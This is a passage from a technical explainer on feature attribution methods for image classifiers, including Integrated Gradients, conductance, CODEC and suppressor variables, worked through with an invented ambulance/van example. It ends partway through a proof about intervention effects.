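ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its final layer, and few readers want a list of 2,048 contributions. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *VisionLogic*, shorten the list with a simple procedure:

1. Calculate each feature's contribution to the logit of the predicted class, and sort the features from the largest contribution to the smallest.
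2. Start with the biases alone.
3. Add the features one at a time in this order, each with its contributions to the logits of all classes.
4. Stop as soon as the originally predicted class has the highest logit. The features added so far are the selected ones.

For example, if we change the invented classifier so that the wheels have an activation of 4 and the van logit has a bias of 0.5, the full logits are 6.5 for ambulance and 6 for van.

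| Added so far | Ambulance | Van | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biases only | 0 | 0.5 | Van |
| Wheels | 4 | 4.5 | Van |
| Wheels and red stripe | 7 | 5.5 | Ambulance |

The procedure selects the wheels and the stripe. The stripe alone would have been enough, with 3 for ambulance against 1.5 for van. The procedure includes the wheels because it sorts features by their contribution to the ambulance logit. The wheels contribute the most to that logit but nothing to the margin. The selected set therefore reproduces the prediction but need not be the smallest set that does. A feature that only lowers the van logit would come late in the order, however much it increased the margin. Since the order depends on a single logit, a term like the one Lerma and Lucas added could also change the selection without changing any prediction.

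Geng and colleagues applied the procedure to four networks trained on ImageNet, using the training images that each network classified correctly, which numbered more than 1.1 million for each network. For each class and feature, they set the threshold for counting the feature as active at the lowest activation with which the procedure had ever selected it for that class. Some networks pass negative activations to the final layer, and the method treats these as separate features with their own thresholds.

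Many features turned out to be active far more often than selected. In one class, a feature of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 was active in 78.1% of the pictures and selected in 10.0%. In another class, a feature of ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, was active in 93.0% and selected in 9.3%. The typical counts per picture are small in all four networks:

| Network | Features in the final layer | Active, median | Selected, median |
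|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 7 | 3 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 1,024 | 9 | 4 |
| Swin-T | 768 | 15 | 7 |

The active counts are so low because they include only features that the procedure selected at least once for the class. The medians were the same for 50,000 pictures not used to set the thresholds.

These figures are direct evidence that a feature can be typical of a class without being among the leading reasons for its predictions. But two parts of the method may exaggerate the gap between how often a feature is active and how often it contributes. The activation threshold depends on a single picture, so if the procedure selects a feature once at an unusually low activation, the feature counts as active in every picture above that level. The stopping rule can also exclude features with large contributions. Suppose three features contribute 5, 4.9 and 4.8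 to the winning logit, and the first is enough to reproduce the prediction. The procedure selects only the first, although the other two matter almost as much. A feature selected in 10% of pictures may therefore contribute substantially in many of the others.

For the same reason, ResNet-50's median of one selected feature doesn't mean that its predictions depend on only one feature. Keeping that feature and setting all the others to zero preserves the prediction, but the procedure doesn't test whether removing it would change the prediction.

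Some features contribute to predictions of hundreds of classes. Geng and colleagues counted the classes in which the procedure selects a feature for at least 1% of the pictures. One ConvNeXt feature met this threshold in 534 of the 1,000 classes, and one Swin feature in 327. At a 5% threshold, the counts were 465 and 241. A feature that supports hundreds of classes can't be specific to any of them, so a feature can contribute to a prediction without being class-specific.

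VisionLogic also searches for the region of a picture that each selected feature responds to. It blurs a region, checks whether the feature's activation falls below the threshold, and enlarges the region if it does not. On 100 pictures, the search found such a region for 99% of the features tested in ViT and 90% in ResNet-50. Blurring randomly placed rectangles of about the same area worked for 81% in ResNet-50, so choosing the location raised the success rate by only nine percentage points. The regions found in ResNet-50 were also large, covering a median of 46% of the picture. This test links a region to a feature's activation, and only the weights link the feature to the class. Geng and colleagues also studied whether seeing the regions helps people predict the network's answers.

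### Deeper layers: gradients and baselines

A feature in an earlier layer has no single weight for a class. Its nearest equivalent is the gradient $\partial y/\partial h_j$, the rate at which an output $y$ changes when the feature's activation changes slightly and the rest of its layer stays the same. Multiplying the two gives activation times gradient:

$$h_j \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

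At the final layer, the gradient of a logit with respect to a feature is the feature's weight, so this formula gives the exact contribution. In earlier layers, it assumes that the gradient would stay the same as the activation fell to zero. ReLUs break this assumption in two ways.

Activation times gradient can miss a feature's contribution when the output is flat at the current activation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so activation times gradient assigns nothing to $x$, even though $x$ is the only input that could have raised the output.

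Multiplying a feature's value by its gradient can make its calculated contribution jump where the gradient changes abruptly. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a ReLU with a bias of −10, whose output is $x - 10$ above 10 and zero below. At $x = 9.99$, this method assigns 0 to $x$. At $x = 10.01$, it assigns 10.01 to $x$ and −10 to the bias, though the output has risen only to 0.01.

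Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to deal with flat regions. It compares the input with a baseline, a second input that stands for the absence of whatever the analyst wants to explain, and averages the gradient over all points on the straight line between the two. They defined it for the inputs of a network, such as pixels. Treating a hidden layer as the input to the rest of the network gives

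$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (h_j - h'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\Big(h' + \alpha(h - h')\Big)\,d\alpha$$

where $h$ holds the layer's activations, $h'$ holds those of the baseline, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For $f(x)$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

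This agreement is no accident. Integrated Gradients always satisfies a property known as completeness:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j = y(h) - y(h')$$

The contributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, so they depend on the baseline, and can depend on it strongly even in the final layer. In the ambulance example, the roof rack has an activation of 0.5, and its weight for ambulance is 2 lower than its weight for van. With a baseline of zero, it contributes 0.5 × (−2) = −1 to ambulance's margin over van. If the baseline is instead its mean activation over the training pictures, and that mean is 1, it contributes (0.5 − 1) × (−2) = +1. Both values are correct, since the feature counts against ambulance relative to having no roof rack and in its favour relative to the average picture.

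Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero score, such as a black image for object recognition. But a black baseline is not always neutral, because any black pixel in the picture matches it and so has a contribution of zero by definition, even if the task is to recognise a black sheepdog. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing the baseline based on what the analyst wants to measure differences against, and in some cases averaging over several baselines.

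Hidden layers bring another choice, the path. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, draw the straight line between the two pictures, not between the two lists of hidden activations. As the picture changes from black to its final form, each hidden unit changes at its own pace. The unit's conductance adds up the effects of those changes on the output:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

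Conductance is complete as well, but it can divide the total differently, because the hidden activations need not move in a straight line.

### Two features that can stand in for each other

A small example shows how far the formulas can disagree. Let two features determine an output by

$$y = \min(h_1 + h_2,\ 1)$$

and let both activations be 1. Their sum is 2, the output can't exceed 1, and so $y = 1$. Either feature would be enough to produce that output by itself. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network with the same behaviour to illustrate saturation.

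At (1, 1) the output is flat, so the gradient and activation times gradient are both 0 for each feature. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) follows the path $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the sum is $2\alpha$. The output rises until $\alpha = 0.5$ and is flat after that, so each feature's gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Each feature therefore contributes 0.5, and the two contributions add up to 1, as completeness requires.

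Removing $h_1$ leaves the output at $\min(0 + 1, 1) = 1$, and so does removing $h_2$. Removing both lowers the output to 0.

| Calculation | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 0 | If the output kept changing at its current rate, how much would it lose as this feature fell to zero? |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much of the rise from the baseline belongs to this feature, if both features grow together? |
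| Removing one feature | 0 | 0 | How much does the output need this feature while the other is present? |
| Removing both features | 1 (joint) | | How much does the output need the pair? |

All four rows are correct, so two methods may disagree on a real network because they measure different things. More computation won't resolve such a disagreement.

The split of 0.5 and 0.5 also depends on the baseline and on the path. Both contributions are 0 if the baseline is (0.5, 0.5), because the output is already 1 there. Now suppose the path brightens an image from black, and $h_1$ rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of the path and $h_2$ during the second. The output reaches 1 before $h_2$ begins to rise, so conductance attributes the entire output to $h_1$, even though both features have the same final activation.

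The zeros in the row for removing one feature are an example of overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for an effect. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, under which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have occurred without it. By that test, the prediction here depends on neither feature. Mueller argues that studies that intervene on one component at a time will systematically miss such causes.

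Integrated Gradients can err in the opposite direction and assign zero to a feature that the output depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Along the straight path from a baseline of zero, $x_1$ is the smaller value, so it receives the whole contribution of 1 and $x_2$ receives 0. Yet setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley method, which adds the features in every order and averages their effects, gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers "seems somewhat subjective".

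*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit on methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if, whenever an output is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function. The paper shows that predicting from a feature's contribution how the output would respond to small changes in that feature can be no more reliable than random guessing across all the networks in a sufficiently rich class. This is because completeness requires the contributions to add up to the output's total change between the baseline and the input, which may differ from how the output changes near the input. Suppose an output depends on one feature, whose baseline is 0. The output rises from 0 to 2 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily,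 passing 1 when the feature reaches 1. The feature's contribution at that point is +1, although increasing it slightly would lower the output.

This result describes the worst case, and trained networks may behave better than the networks in the proof. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. Their theorem does not cover linear models, so the exact contributions at the final layer still hold. In other cases, they suggest choosing a change of interest, making it, and running the network again.

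Dhamdhere and colleagues compared how well the formulas predict the effect of removing a filter, the unit that produces a channel, using 100 pictures and GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. For each picture and each measure, they removed the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time. They then correlated the scores with the drop in the logit of the predicted class.

| Measure | Correlation with the drop in the logit |
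|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 |
| Internal influence (average gradient along the path) | 0.49 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Activation times gradient | 0.92 |

Among the most active filters, then, the strength of activation gave almost no information about how much the logit depended on them. Activation times gradient came first, but Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that the test favours this formula, because removing one filter at a time is close to a gradient calculation itself. The test would also favour it in the example with two interchangeable features, where the test and the formula both give zero. The correlations also do not cover the same filters, because each measure was tested on its own top ten.

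### CODEC: contributions across a whole network

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) calculate the contributions of hidden units throughout a network and look for groups of units that contribute together, a method they call CODEC. They mainly study ResNet-50. For each of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, they take the highest logit as the output to explain and calculate Integrated Gradients for the hidden units, approximating the integral with ten steps from a baseline picture to the actual one. They then sum the contributions over all positions in each channel, which gives a table for each layer with one row per channel and one column per picture.

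They first measured how concentrated the contributions are, using the Hoyer index. For $n$ channels with values $c_j$, the index is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_j |c_j| \Big/ \sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

The sparsity index is 0 when all channels have values of equal size and 1 when only one channel has a nonzero value. In the ambulance example, the four activations (3, 2, 2 and 0.5) have an index of 0.19. The contributions to the ambulance logit (3, 3, 0 and −0.5) have an index of 0.48, and the contributions to the margin (0, 2, 0 and −1) have an index of 0.66. Melander and colleagues also found that contributions were sparser than activations in every ResNet-50 layer they examined, and that the contributions became sparser with depth. Most of the activity in a layer thus seems to have little effect on the winning logit. When they replaced that logit with its margin over the second-highest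 one, the contributions were about as sparse, but they didn't necessarily come from the same channels.

Unlike an activation after a ReLU, a contribution can be negative. The same channel can raise the logit at one position in a picture and lower it at another, so a channel with a positive part of 5 and a negative part of −4 has a net contribution of 1. In the early layers, the sizes of the two parts were closely related, and channels with large positive parts tended to have large negative ones. This relationship weakened with depth, and later channels tended more towards one sign. One possible explanation, which Melander and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that early channels need both signs to cancel out the correlations between neighbouring parts of a picture, as cells in the retina do.

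The last step is to train a sparse autoencoder on the contributions instead of the activations. Each item in its dictionary is a set of channel weights, which Melander and colleagues call a contribution mode. The autoencoder represents each picture's contributions as a combination of a few modes. With three times as many modes as channels, it recovered 85% of the variation on average. Two modes in an intermediate layer were strongly associated with violins. Maps of the pixels that acted through them highlighted things such as shiny wood and hands, both in pictures of violins and in pictures of other classes.

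In the intermediate layers of ResNet-50, contribution modes correlated more strongly with ImageNet classes than modes from an autoencoder trained on activations. Melander and colleagues stress that the autoencoder had no access to the labels. But the contributions contain information about the class, because each picture's contributions are calculated for the logit of its predicted class. At the final layer, for example, all pictures predicted to be pandas have their activations multiplied by the panda weights. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the choice of logit rather than from how the network organises its features. In a vision transformer, activation modes had the higher correlations in two of the three types of layer.

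Melander and colleagues trained the modes on positive contributions only, so the modes don't show which channels lowered the winning logit. They also don't show which channels helped the winning class by lowering a rival's logit, because the calculation covers one logit at a time.

### Is a contribution a direct causal measure?

Melander and colleagues call a unit's contribution "a direct causal measure" and contrast it with activations, whose causal influence researchers must show by removing or altering units. Among the earlier studies of retina models they cite, *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues, 2019) uses attribution more modestly. It determines the relative importance of the model's internal cells and derives hypotheses that experiments on real retinas can test.

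The claim is partly right, because the gradients come from the network's own arithmetic, not from patterns in a collection of pictures. If a feature has no path to the output, its gradient and contribution are zero everywhere, however often it appears with a class. In the ambulance example, a street feature with no path to the ambulance output would contribute nothing, even though it correlates with ambulances.

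A causal effect, however, is always the effect of a particular change. Integrated Gradients adds up the effects of many tiny changes along a path from a baseline, mostly at points that don't correspond to any real picture. Analysts more often want to know what would happen without the feature, which the contribution doesn't measure. In the example with two interchangeable features, each has a contribution of 0.5, but removing either one has no effect. The supplement to the CODEC paper states that a positive contribution predicts a decrease in the output if one removes the unit. "Predicts" is the better word because the decrease may not occur, so the prediction needs testing.

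The supplement also reports a limit on completeness in vision transformers. Information can bypass a block's attention and processing layers through a direct connection, so the contributions of the units inside those layers don't add up to the whole output. For ResNet-50, the standard choice of output is a single logit, which has the weakness that Lerma and Lucas exploited.

"Causal estimates" is a fairer name for these contributions. Unlike activations and class frequencies, they depend on the network's mechanism, but they also depend on the choice of output, baseline and path. Melander and colleagues tested them by removing channels, and those experiments are better evidence of causal influence than the formula.

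### From single predictions to a whole class

Contributions belong to one picture at a time, but an auditor may want to know what supports a class in general. Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, average a feature's contribution over many pictures. For feature $f$ and class $c$, with $N$ pictures,

$$IM^{f,c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{weight}_n^{f,c} \cdot \mathrm{feature}_n^{f,c}$$

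The weights come from whichever heatmap method the analyst uses, such as Grad-CAM. For tasks with many classes, averaging only over the pictures that belong to the class saves time. On eight datasets, mostly medical, keeping between 5% and 25% of the features gave the same performance as keeping all of them.

At the final layer, a feature's average contribution is its weight times its mean activation. Suppose that in ambulance pictures the red stripe has a mean activation of 2.4 and the wheels have a mean activation of 3. With the weights of the invented classifier, the stripe adds an average of 3.6 to the ambulance logit and the wheels add 3, so the stripe contributes more despite its lower mean activation. Their average contributions to the margin over van are 2.4 for the stripe and 0 for the wheels. An average may not show that a feature raises the logit in half of the pictures and lowers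 it in the rest.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested whether contributions can identify the features useful for recognising a class. They chose filters by their average score for each label, then trained a simple classifier on those filters to tell five labels apart. Over four such tasks, with about 30 training pictures per label, accuracy was 88% using 20 filters chosen by conductance, 84% using activation times gradient and 60% using activation. Conductance has an advantage over activation because its calculation starts from the logit of the predicted label, as with CODEC's modes.

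Summit, the 2019 system in which Hohman and colleagues found a feature for hands holding a fish, instead summarises a class by counting both activations and connections. The network is InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. For each picture and layer, Summit takes the maximum activation of each channel and expresses it as a share of the layer's total. It then keeps channels, starting with the strongest, as long as their combined share does not exceed 3%. For instance, if the largest shares are 1.5%, 1.2% and 0.9%, it keeps two channels. A channel's count is the number of the class's pictures for which it is kept.

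Summit calculates the connections between channels separately. Each channel is a sum of grids of values, one for each channel in the previous layer. Summit takes the largest value in each grid as the influence of the earlier channel on the later one. For each picture, it records the five strongest influences on every later channel, then counts how often each connection appears across the class. It then treats the channels as points in a network and runs Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm Google used to rank web pages. This favours channels that are often highly active and well connected to others like them. The top-ranked channels and their connections form the class's "attribution graph".

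Despite the graph's name, its links measure how strongly one channel feeds the next, not how much a channel contributes to the class. The last layer in the graph comes before the one that calculates the logits, so two networks that differed only in their final weights would produce the same graphs, even if one used the hands as evidence for a tench and the other as evidence against. Taking the largest value in each grid also tends to hide inhibition, because a channel that suppresses the next one nearly everywhere can still have a positive value at one position.

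A reader also can't infer an effect on the class by following the links from an early channel to a late one. Mueller explains why with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of ducking. But the hiker doesn't survive because of the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger. Similarly, an early feature in a network has zero total effect on the logit if it raises a later feature that supports the class and another that opposes it by the same amount.

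## Why correlation with a class does not establish contribution

A feature can be associated with a class without supporting predictions of that class, or support those predictions without being associated with the class. Two features are enough to show both cases.

### Four combinations

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, distinguish features that influence a model's output from features that are associated with the label. In a linear model, a feature influences the output if its weight is not zero. A feature $x_j$ is associated with the label $y$ if the two are statistically dependent, so that knowing one changes the probabilities of the other:

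$$p(x_j, y) \neq p(x_j)\,p(y)$$

They don't define influence precisely for more complex models. For a classifier's internal features, a reasonable definition is that the model uses a feature for a margin if changing that feature alone can change the margin.

The invented ambulance classifier already covers three of the four combinations. For the fourth, suppose it also has a feature for reddish light, such as sunset light, which is equally common in pictures of ambulances and vans.

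| | Used for the margin over van | Not used for the margin over van |
|---|---|---|
| **Associated with ambulances** | Red stripe: more frequent in ambulances, and its weights differ | Street: more frequent in ambulances, but both weights are 0 |
| **Not associated with ambulances** | Reddish light: equally frequent in both, but the model uses it to correct the stripe feature | Wheels: active in every picture of both, with equal weights |

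Class frequency would give the right idea about the stripe and the wheels, but not about the street or the light.

### Associated but unused: two identical features

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a minimal example of an associated feature that the model doesn't use. Two features always have the same activation $X$, and the model's output is simply the second one:

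$$H = (X, X), \qquad F(H) = H_2$$

An analyst fits a linear regression as a probe, predicting the output from the first feature alone. Its slope is $\mathrm{cov}(X, X)/\mathrm{var}(X) = 1$, so the probe predicts that raising the first feature by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the actual effect is 0.

More data wouldn't help, because the two features are equal in every example. Their class frequencies, selectivities and correlations with the output are equal too, so no statistic computed from one feature at a time can show which of them the model uses.

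Exact copies are an extreme case, but sparse autoencoders can produce something similar. Guo and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can split one concept between several latents, whose activations then depend on one another. A latent can therefore be strongly associated with the output because it is correlated with another latent that contributes to the output.

### Used but unassociated: suppressor variables

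The opposite case comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two recording channels. The first picks up the signal of interest $s$ together with a distractor $d$, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the distractor:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

A model that computes $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $s$ exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so both channels influence the output equally strongly, even though $x_2$ contains no information about $s$. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

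In the ambulance classifier, the stripe feature might respond to reddish light as well as to stripes. An ambulance in daylight and a plain van at sunset could then both produce a stripe activation of 2. The light feature is 0 for the ambulance and 2 for the van, so subtracting it from the stripe activation leaves 2 for the ambulance and 0 for the van. Without the light feature, the final layer would receive the same input for both vehicles.

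A suppressor differs from evidence against a class. The roof rack feature lowers the ambulance margin because roof racks are more common on vans, so its activation is informative about the class on its own. The light feature is a suppressor because its activation is informative about the class only when combined with the stripe feature's.

A suppressor can even have the largest weight in the model. Haufe and colleagues construct two classes whose means differ by 3 in the first channel and are equal in the second. Noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, and the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. In their sample, the correlation with the label is 0.83 for the first channel, 0.04 for the second, and 0.92 for the weighted combination. Their settings imply that a classifier would mislabel about 7% of examples using the first channel alone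 and about 1% using both.

Haufe and colleagues allow the channels to be any features derived from the original measurements, including by nonlinear processing. Their argument therefore covers the activations that a network passes to its linear final layer, as well as brain recordings and model inputs.

### Weights and activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues conclude that a linear model has two descriptions, which answer different questions. Its weights $W$ show how to calculate the outputs $\hat{s}$ from the features $x$. Its activation patterns $A$ show how the features vary with those outputs:

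$$\hat{s} = W^\top x, \qquad x = A\hat{s} + \varepsilon$$

They prove that if the remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the outputs, only one $A$ is possible:

$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the features and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ that of the outputs. With a single output, the pattern's entry for feature $j$ is

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x_j, \hat{s})}{\mathrm{var}(\hat{s})}$$

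In the heartbeat example, assume that $s$ and $d$ are independent. The output is $\hat{s} = s$, so its covariance with the first channel is $\mathrm{cov}(s + d, s) = \mathrm{var}(s)$ and its covariance with the second is $\mathrm{cov}(d, s) = 0$. Dividing by $\mathrm{var}(s)$ gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first channel contains the signal. The same formula is less useful for the two identical features.

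| Example | Weights | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressor: the model computes $x_1 - x_2$ | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Identical features: the model uses only the second | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

The pattern leaves out a feature that the model uses and includes one that the model doesn't use. It therefore measures association with the model's output and is not a corrected version of the weights.

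Whether the pattern or the weights are more useful depends on the purpose. A surgeon who wants to avoid damaging a brain function needs the pattern, which shows where the function's signal appears. An engineer building a device that decodes a patient's intentions needs the weights. The pattern and the weights agree on which features matter only if the features are uncorrelated, since each entry of the pattern is then the weight multiplied by a positive number. A classifier's features are seldom uncorrelated, because things like wheels, stripes and streets tend to appear together.

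### How common explanation methods treat a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what a dozen or so explanation methods do in a case of this kind. The label $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the two features are

$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are Gaussian with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $c$. The best classifier is linear, with weights

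$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

where $\alpha$ scales the two weights to a total length of 1. Unless the noise is uncorrelated, the classifier uses $x_2$ to cancel part of the noise in $x_1$.

| Method | Result for the suppressor $x_2$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $w_2$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $w_2$ times the distance from the baseline |
| LIME, which fits a linear model around the input | Approximately proportional to $w_2$ |
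| Setting the feature to zero | Squared error rises by $\alpha^2 c^2 \sigma_1^2$ |
| Shuffling the feature's values between examples | Squared error rises by $2\alpha^2 c^2 \sigma_1^2$ |
| SHAP, a Shapley method, with features treated as independent | $w_2 x_2$ |
| SHAP with dependence between features | Not zero, and also depends on $x_1$ |
| Smallest change to the input that reaches the decision boundary | Includes a change to $x_2$ |
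| Activation pattern | 0 |
| Average output for each value of the feature | 0 |

The table gives the correct Integrated Gradients result for a linear model. The paper's own formula contains squared activations, which can't be right when the gradient is constant. The paper's conclusion that the suppressor receives a nonzero score still holds.

Ablation has the same problem. With $\sigma_1^2 = 0.8$, $\sigma_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, setting $x_1$ to zero raises the squared error by 1.02, and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it by 0.25. Ablation would thus correctly show that the classifier uses the suppressor.

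The methods that give zero rely on how the features vary together in the data. For example, the average output doesn't change with $x_2$, because when $x_2$ is high and $c$ is positive, $x_1$ also tends to be high, and the classifier's subtraction cancels that rise exactly. The version of SHAP that accounts for these correlations still generally gives $x_2$ a nonzero value. It averages each feature's effect on the expected output over the orders in which the features could become known, and $x_2$ has no effect when it comes first but does when it comes second, where it corrects $x_1$.

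These results are exact for a linear problem with the best possible classifier and a suppressor that is independent of the label. In a trained network, the cancellation would probably be imperfect, so the activation pattern would not be exactly zero.

### A method that discounts suppressors

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend activation patterns to nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

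1. Fit a linear model that approximates the classifier near the input, as LIME does.
2. Calculate this linear model's output $\tilde{y}$ for the training examples, giving more weight to examples close to the input.
3. Calculate how each feature varies with $\tilde{y}$ across the weighted examples:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_\Pi(x, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{var}_\Pi(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

$\Pi$ is the weighting, and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the estimate stable. The method uses $\tilde{y}$ instead of the true label because an explanation based on the true label would describe the task rather than the model.

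In a test with three features, the label depended on whether two hidden signals had the same sign, and the third feature was a suppressor. LIME, a version of SHAP and the gradient all assigned the suppressor substantial importance, while PatternLocal assigned it almost none. Gjølbye and colleagues also offer a proof for this case, but it uses the covariances of the whole dataset, whereas PatternLocal uses those of a neighbourhood. In a very small neighbourhood, the features vary almost independently and the pattern becomes proportional to the gradient, which gives the suppressor importance, so the neighbourhood must be wide enough to capture the correlated noise.

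On artificial images of block shapes in noise, PatternLocal usually located the shapes better than other explanation methods. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated, simple edge filters, which don't use the classifier, did about as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned the methods' settings using the known correct answers for validation images, and such answers aren't available for a real classifier. PatternLocal needs training examples near the input, and it works best when images line up with one another, as in brain scans but not ordinary photographs.

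Like activation patterns, it also gives two identical features the same score even when the model uses only one of them.

### Is it a mistake to credit a suppressor?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that marking a feature as important when it is not associated with the target misleads the people who use the explanation. Suppose that a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and that normal blood pressure depends on age. A model can then diagnose the disease better by adjusting blood pressure for age, but a doctor who learns that age was "important" may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor. The paper therefore proposes that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is associated with the target.

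The same concern applies to audits. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be using sex as evidence about performance or to remove the effect of sex from another feature. A nonzero weight is consistent with both explanations, which call for different responses.

The case for the other side is that an explanation of a model should report what the model computes. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, make it using Shapley values. One version of these values takes the correlations between features into account, and the other breaks them. In a linear model with weights $\beta$ and feature means $\mu$, the second version gives feature $i$

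$$\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$$

A feature's contribution is zero if the model doesn't use the feature. A suppressor has a nonzero weight, so its contribution is nonzero whenever its value differs from its mean.

Chen and colleagues trained a model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. The version that keeps the correlations gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model. In a second test, they ranked the features of loan applicants and set the top ones to their average values. This reduced the predicted risk of default far more when the rankings came from the version that breaks the correlations.

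They don't think breaking the correlations is always better, though. When they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the version that keeps the correlations found more of the 40. A biologist would use the model only to learn about the genes. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) similarly recommends breaking the correlations for an explanation in court and keeping them for one in a hospital.

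The two sides are mostly answering different questions, as the two small examples show.

| Question | Unused copy | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Is the feature associated with the class? | Yes | No |
| Does the output change if only this feature changes inside the model? | No | Yes |
| Does the output change if the thing it responds to changes in the scene? | Yes | No |

In the last row, turning the light in a scene red raises both the stripe feature and the light feature. The model's subtraction cancels the two increases, so the output stays the same. Changing the light feature alone does alter the output, but only a researcher with access to the network can do that. With the two identical features, a change in the scene alters the output because it raises both copies, including the one the model uses. Changing only the unused copy has no effect on the output.

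A suppressor therefore contributes to a prediction, and a method that gives it zero leaves out part of the computation. An engineer would need to know about the suppressor, since the classifier would start to confuse vans with ambulances if the light feature stopped working. It is a mistake to infer from a feature's contribution that the feature is evidence for the class, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* is right that many readers will do so. The paper also concedes that a developer who wants to remove unused features needs a different explanation from a regulator or a doctor. Reporting each feature's association with the class next to its contribution would serve all three better than a single importance score.

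### Observed activations do not determine the effect of an intervention

Statistics calculated for one feature at a time fail on the identical features. Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, no statistic calculated from observed activations and outputs can succeed.

Let $H$ be the list of activations for an input, $F(H)$ the model's output, and $\Delta(H)$ the change that a researcher makes to the activations. The quantity of interest is the first-order effect of this change, averaged over inputs, which they call the intervention attribution:

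$$\alpha(\Delta) = E\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

For each input, a first-order estimate of the change in the output is the sum of each feature's change times the output's gradient with respect to that feature. If the only change is setting one feature to zero, the average estimate across inputs is minus the average of that feature's activation times its gradient.

Observation isn't enough to establish contribution. Suppose the data contain only two activation lists, (0, 0) with an output of 0 and (1, 1) with an output of 1. Many functions fit these data perfectly.

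| Output function | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (1, 1) | Effect of raising $h_1$ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $h_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $10h_1 - 9h_2$ | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The data never show one feature changing without the other, so they contain no information about what such a change would do.

The general argument works in the same way. Let $V$ contain all the directions in which the observed activations differ from one another, along with combinations of those directions. Take any direction $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and any observed point $x_1$, and define a second output function:

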